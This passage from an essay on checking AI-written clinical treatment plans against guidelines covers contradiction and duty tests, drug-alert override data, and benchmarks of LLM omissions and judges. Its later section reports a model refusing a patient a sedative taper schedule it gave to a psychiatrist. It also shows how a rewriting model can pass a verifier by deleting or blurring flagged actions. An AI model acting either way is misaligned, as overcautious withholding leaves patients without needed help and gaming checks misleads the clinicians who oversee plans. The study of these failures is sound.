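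The study relied on only one clinician, and its model, gpt-oss-120b, is well behind today's leading models. The prompt also required decisive advice, such as "Stop diltiazem" instead of "Review cardiac medications", which may have led the model to recommend action too soon. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it couldn't account for a patient's wishes if nobody had recorded them.

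### Patients whom no guideline covers

For some patients, the standard treatments have failed or aren't possible, and no guideline covers what to do next. A verifier might find no relevant rule, or it might flag the plan for omitting a treatment the patient can't have.

*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 639 questions based on published reports of unusual cases. Each question describes a patient for whom the usual options have run out and asks for the next step. Physicians checked every question and answer. GPT-5.2 matched the report's answer 56% of the time, and three medical models did so 37% to 42% of the time. Adding retrieved case reports to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's score to about 82%.

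A doctor would probably see a smaller improvement, because the collection included the report behind each question, and no such report would exist yet for a new patient. Even when the researchers supplied that report directly, the models made many errors. The leading models often answered a slightly different question, for example by adding treatments to the one the report described.

A case report describes only what one team did for one patient, and doctors may be less likely to publish an unusual treatment that failed. A verifier can show such reports to a clinician as precedents, but it shouldn't flag a plan for differing from one. If no guideline applies, it should report this and send the plan to a specialist.

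### Should a broken rule block the plan?

At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors who want to override a warning that two drugs are contraindicated together must contact a pharmacist for a password, which changes daily, and enter a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, examined a year of these alerts. After they merged repeated alerts for the same patient, doctor and drugs, 170 remained. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 cases and went ahead in 111.

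The 65% override rate is within the range reported for ordinary prescribing software, but here nobody could override an alert by accident, so all 111 prescriptions were deliberate. The researchers found no recorded harm from these combinations in up to 28 months of follow-up. With only 111 cases, the true rate of harm could still be about 3%, and some harm may have gone unrecorded, so the study doesn't prove that the doctors were right.

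An automatic veto would have stopped the 111 prescriptions for which doctors overrode the alert, as well as the 59 they cancelled. It couldn't have separated the two groups by drug, because the most common pair, a statin with a fibrate (both lower blood fats), appears 35 times among the overrides and eight times among the cancellations. But the alerts did some good, since doctors also cancelled several riskier combinations.

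The verapamil case suggests another limit on vetoes. Blocking a new drug usually leaves the patient as they were, at least for a while, so a veto can be reasonable for "start verapamil". The same veto could be dangerous for "continue verapamil", even though both plans break the same rule, because it would stop a treatment the patient may depend on.

People who favour contradiction checks can reasonably reply that a flag need not block the plan, because the clinician can give a reason and go ahead. The verifier has to establish only that the plan breaks the metformin rule, and the clinician is responsible for whether the plan is still right for the patient. For the frail 80-year-old, a note that her doctor withdrew the four drugs as part of end-of-life care would be reason enough, and the verifier could use it to avoid raising the same flag at her next visit. Nasuhara and colleagues similarly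 suggest temporarily silencing an alert once a doctor has overridden it for the same patient and drugs.

The system in Hokkaido let doctors choose from several reasons for overriding an alert, such as an emergency or an adjusted dose. Nearly all of them chose "others", so the researchers couldn't tell why doctors had overridden the alerts.

More specific questions might work better. If a plan includes metformin at an eGFR of 38, the questions could be whether the patient already takes it and when the next kidney test is due. Both answers affect whether the plan is acceptable, and a program can check them against the record. This check matters even more if a language model wrote the plan, because the model can produce a plausible reason for almost any departure from a guideline. A reason should count only if the patient's record supports it or a clinician has confirmed it.

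## Can the check notice what a plan leaves out?

A plan can be dangerous without violating any prohibition. For example, chemotherapy can reactivate a hepatitis B infection that the patient doesn't know about, and the resulting liver damage is sometimes fatal. If a guideline therefore calls for a hepatitis B test before chemotherapy, and a model's plan starts chemotherapy without mentioning the test, Z3 finds no contradiction.

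```
chemo = Bool("chemo")
hepB_test = Bool("hepB_test")

s = Solver()
s.add(Implies(chemo, hepB_test))   # rule
s.add(chemo)                       # plan
print(s.check())                   # prints: sat
```

Nothing in the plan rules out the test, so Z3 can set "hepB_test" to true, as if somebody had ordered it. A language model that applied the three verdicts correctly would answer "neutral", because silence about a test doesn't contradict a recommendation to do it.

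A contradiction test can safely ignore silence about a forbidden action, but not about a required one.

| | Guideline forbids the action | Guideline requires the action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan includes it | Contradiction, rightly flagged | No contradiction, rightly passed |
| Plan doesn't mention it | No contradiction, rightly passed | No contradiction, wrongly passed |

### Testing for duties

A verifier can catch the missing blood test by treating the recommendation as a duty of the form "if C holds, do A". It flags the plan when both of these are true:

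- the patient facts and the plan together entail C
- the patient facts and the plan together do not entail A

Here C is "the patient gets chemotherapy", and A is "the patient gets a hepatitis B test or already has a recent result". The plan entails C but not A, so the verifier flags the plan.

Treating the plan as complete has the same effect. Any action the plan doesn't list then counts as one that won't happen, which adds a line to the program.

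```
s.add(Not(hepB_test))   # not in the plan
```

The rule now requires the test and the plan excludes it, so Z3 prints "unsat". This assumption should cover only the plan's actions, because a missing eGFR is still unknown. A developer should leave the line out if the record already contains a recent hepatitis B result.

The duty test needs a wider search than a contradiction test. To find contraindications, the verifier can search for the drugs in the plan, but it can't search for a test that nobody mentioned. It has to retrieve every duty that might follow from the patient's conditions and treatments, and the hepatitis B rule may be in a guideline on liver disease. A narrow search can miss such a rule. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' Crohn's disease case, the antibiotics were in a section the model didn't receive. But a wide search can also make the model perform worse. When Lu and colleagues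 gave MedDEx all nine of their lung cancer guidelines instead of only the relevant one, agreement between its plans and the doctors' plans fell by 15.7 percentage points.

Checking more duties also produces more false alarms. If each check has a 2% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18% for a plan with ten actions and about 45% for 30 duties. Some flags will be technically correct but useless, because another clinic has already done the test or the plan covers only today's visit.

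### How often AI plans leave something out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten variants of each, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, including how harmful it would be to leave out the appropriate ones. The latest version (2026) covers 45 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources. Its main analysis uses 20 of the models and all four tools.

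Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm. The four retrieval tools had the lowest rates of severe error. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. In an earlier version with 31 models, omissions made up 76.6% of all errors, according to *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026).

The researchers also scored a hypothetical plan to do nothing. It could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system they tested. This plan would pass every contradiction test against a list of prohibitions.

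The share of omissions is probably somewhat overestimated. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if an answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect in a short reply. The evidence on severe errors is more convincing, because an error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

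The study also included a randomised experiment in which 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They wrote better plans with AI help than with conventional resources, but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. When they consulted GPT-5.4, they often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own or the model's. A clinician who makes the final decision therefore won't reliably fill the gaps in a plan, even when the AI has suggested the missing action.

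Omissions are more common in some parts of care than in others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. The table gives averages across all 30 models.

| Stage of care | Required decisions omitted | Decisions wrong |
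|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Staging the cancer | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Models often left out tests such as hepatitis B screening and checks of organ function before treatment. A contradiction test would flag almost nothing in these lists of initial tests, since nearly every test the models proposed was appropriate. But the averages include some small, weak models. GPT-5.1 omitted only 1.9% of the required decisions about initial tests and 0.8% of those about treatment, so omissions are much rarer with a strong model and a well-specified request.

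### Recognising a recommendation and following it

A model can identify a recommendation and still fail to apply it. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had a language model write a conversation around each one. In the detection task, the tested model had to identify the recommendation that a clinician applied in the conversation. In the adherence task, the researchers cut the conversation off just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and the tested model wrote the next reply. Another model judged whether that reply was consistent with the recommendation.

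They repeated the analysis on 6,632 safety-critical recommendations, meaning that an omission, delay or mistake could cause death or severe harm within hours to days. These are the results for three of the eight models.

| Model | Detected, all | Followed, all | Detected, safety-critical | Followed, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 63.2% | 86.9% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.6% | 50.0% | 93.6% | 48.7% |
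| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 21.8% | 82.6% | 16.7% |

Across the eight models, detection ranged from 71.1% to 89.6% and adherence from 21.8% to 63.2%. Every model detected a larger share of the safety-critical recommendations than of the full set, but followed a smaller share.

Some of the replies counted as non-adherent may still have been safe. A clinician might reasonably ask another question before making the recommendation, and the study doesn't separate replies that omitted a recommendation from replies that contradicted it. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Even so, the low adherence rates are a reason to give the verifier each duty to check instead of relying on it to identify what the plan should contain.

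### Why "Is anything missing?" is a poor question

Developers commonly ask a judge to look for omissions along with other faults. Bergamaschi and colleagues, for example, used a prompt that listed omissions among four things to check for in material extracted from guidelines.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested LLM judges on clinical notes written from consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note was complete and the other had a single planted error. The error was a missing fact, such as an allergy, in 298 pairs and added or altered content in 202. The judge read the consultation transcript and one note at a time.

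The eight judge designs combine three choices: whether to check only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether to answer yes or no or give a score out of 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. The researchers measured

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower + half the share of ties

A perfect judge gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

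| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
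| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Asking eight times, using scores, and asking about completeness each helped a little. None of the eight designs could usefully flag individual notes. The two yes/no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

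Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers explicitly told a judge they already used in production to report omissions, its score rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. They also had a program rewrite the prompts and keep the versions that did best, but the gains disappeared on new consultations. Letting a plain judge reason at length raised its score from 0.57 to 0.67.

Fox and colleagues explain that an omission leaves no text for the judge to flag. In their remedy, one model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another marks each fact as present or absent in the note. This method scored 0.79 on omissions, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best of the eight designs on the same pairs. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, it got 0.63. About a third of the improvement therefore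 came from having the list, and the rest from asking about each fact separately.

The answers also have to be kept separate, because each note had about 38 facts to check and one missing allergy barely changes the average. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the facts and flawed ones 92.9%. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact was missing worked better.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
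|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate checks, critical facts only | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Separate checks, less important facts too | 59.0% | 35.7% |
| Listing and checking in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best practical method caught little more than a third of the flawed notes. The pipeline resembles the process the researchers used to build the test, which may have raised its score, although a simpler fact-by-fact method with its own prompts scored about as well. On 261 real notes, false alarms rose to 22% for the separate checks and 44% for the single prompt, so any hospital would have to set its own thresholds.

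The pipeline was also much worse at finding added or altered content, scoring 0.66, so a verifier would need to run an omission check alongside its contradiction check.

### From clinical notes to treatment plans

These results concern notes checked against transcripts, but the explanation should apply equally to plans, because a missing hepatitis B test also leaves no text to point at. The remedy closely resembles the duty test, in which the verifier first lists the duties and then asks about each one, for example, "Does this plan order a hepatitis B test, or does the record contain a recent result?" In Ghafouri's study, a fixed rule that looked for each required laboratory check caught all 38 skipped checks, which fits this pattern.

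Listing what a treatment plan should include is harder than listing the facts in a transcript. A transcript contains everything said in the consultation, and Fox and colleagues' extraction recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down independently. For a plan, a verifier has to search many guidelines and work out which duties apply to the patient. It may also have to check timing, because a hepatitis B test scheduled after the first dose of chemotherapy doesn't satisfy a rule that requires the test beforehand.

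Guidelines have an advantage over transcripts because many already grade their recommendations. Two models agreed on the importance of transcript facts barely more than chance would predict (kappa of 0.18) until the researchers gave them written criteria. With graded guidelines, a hospital could begin by checking only the strong recommendations. A clinician would still need to pick out the steps whose omission could do serious harm, because a strongly recommended yearly flu vaccine matters less to a patient starting chemotherapy than the hepatitis B test does.

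Clinicians don't always agree on what counts as a serious gap. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a program had flagged in 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of the omissions meaningful, but the two agreed that an omission was meaningful in only 28.4% of cases. The program flagged the ten most likely omissions in every summary, even the good ones, so a stricter cutoff might produce fewer useless flags.

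### Plans that pass by saying less

A safety score that counts only harmful statements can make silence look safe. Gringras tested six models on 60 medical scenarios and scored the harm from what they wrote separately from the harm of what they left out. In one scenario, a patient has taken alprazolam, a sedative, every day for three years. Their psychiatrist has retired, they have ten days of pills left, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded replies, but gave one each time the request came from a psychiatrist. (Ten days is too short for a safe withdrawal, so the patient also needed a new prescription, which the model did advise them to seek.)

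The extreme case of omission is a blank reply. GPT-5.2 returned no text in 86 of 600 runs, probably because it had used up its output limit in nearly all of them. If scoring counted only harmful statements, all 86 would be rated harmless.

Gringras suggests that training may cause some of this withholding if it heavily penalises harmful statements but barely penalises silence. The data are consistent with that explanation, but the study didn't test it directly, and models that Gringras had ranked as more safety-trained did not withhold more from patients. The study used scenarios chosen to set caution against helpfulness, so they don't show how often models withhold advice in ordinary use.

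Deleting an action from a plan never creates a contradiction, though adding one might, because statements that can all be true together can still all be true after one is removed. If a verifier keeps sending a plan back until no contradiction remains, the model rewriting it can always succeed by deleting whatever the verifier flagged.

In the metformin example, the model could pass the check by removing the drug. The new plan would repeat the kidney tests and refer the woman to a dietitian, but leave her diabetes untreated. Vague wording would also pass, because "optimise diabetes treatment" doesn't contradict any rule about metformin.

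A duty to treat her diabetes would catch the first version, but it has to be specific to catch the second. Gringras's results show what a loose standard can miss. One scoring guide gave a reply at most a mild penalty if it offered the user any practical way forward, including a referral. A judge using that guide found no omission harm in 477 of 551 replies that a more detailed review had marked down. Physicians who used the same guide agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, so the fault was mainly in the guide. (Claude Opus 4.6 did the detailed review, including of its own replies.)

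Developers can also compare the plan before and after each rewrite, which requires no guideline. If an action has disappeared or become vaguer, the program can prompt the model for a replacement or a reason, and show the change to the clinician.

A duty test alone would reward plans that include too much, because a plan that ordered every test in the guideline would pass. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave models a detailed checklist of what to cover. Decision scores rose for 28 of the 30 models, but 28 also made more claims that the record didn't support, and safety scores fell for 19. One answer recommended interrupting a patient's radiotherapy without first checking whether the treatment was still under way.

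Running both tests in the loop prevents the model from passing by deleting the metformin or by adding every possible treatment. For the woman with an eGFR of 25, the model would have to replace metformin with another diabetes drug that her kidneys can tolerate. Sometimes no plan can pass both tests, as with the dizzy man whose guidelines both require and forbid an SGLT2 inhibitor. The loop should then stop and show a clinician the two rules, since further rewriting can only hide the conflict.
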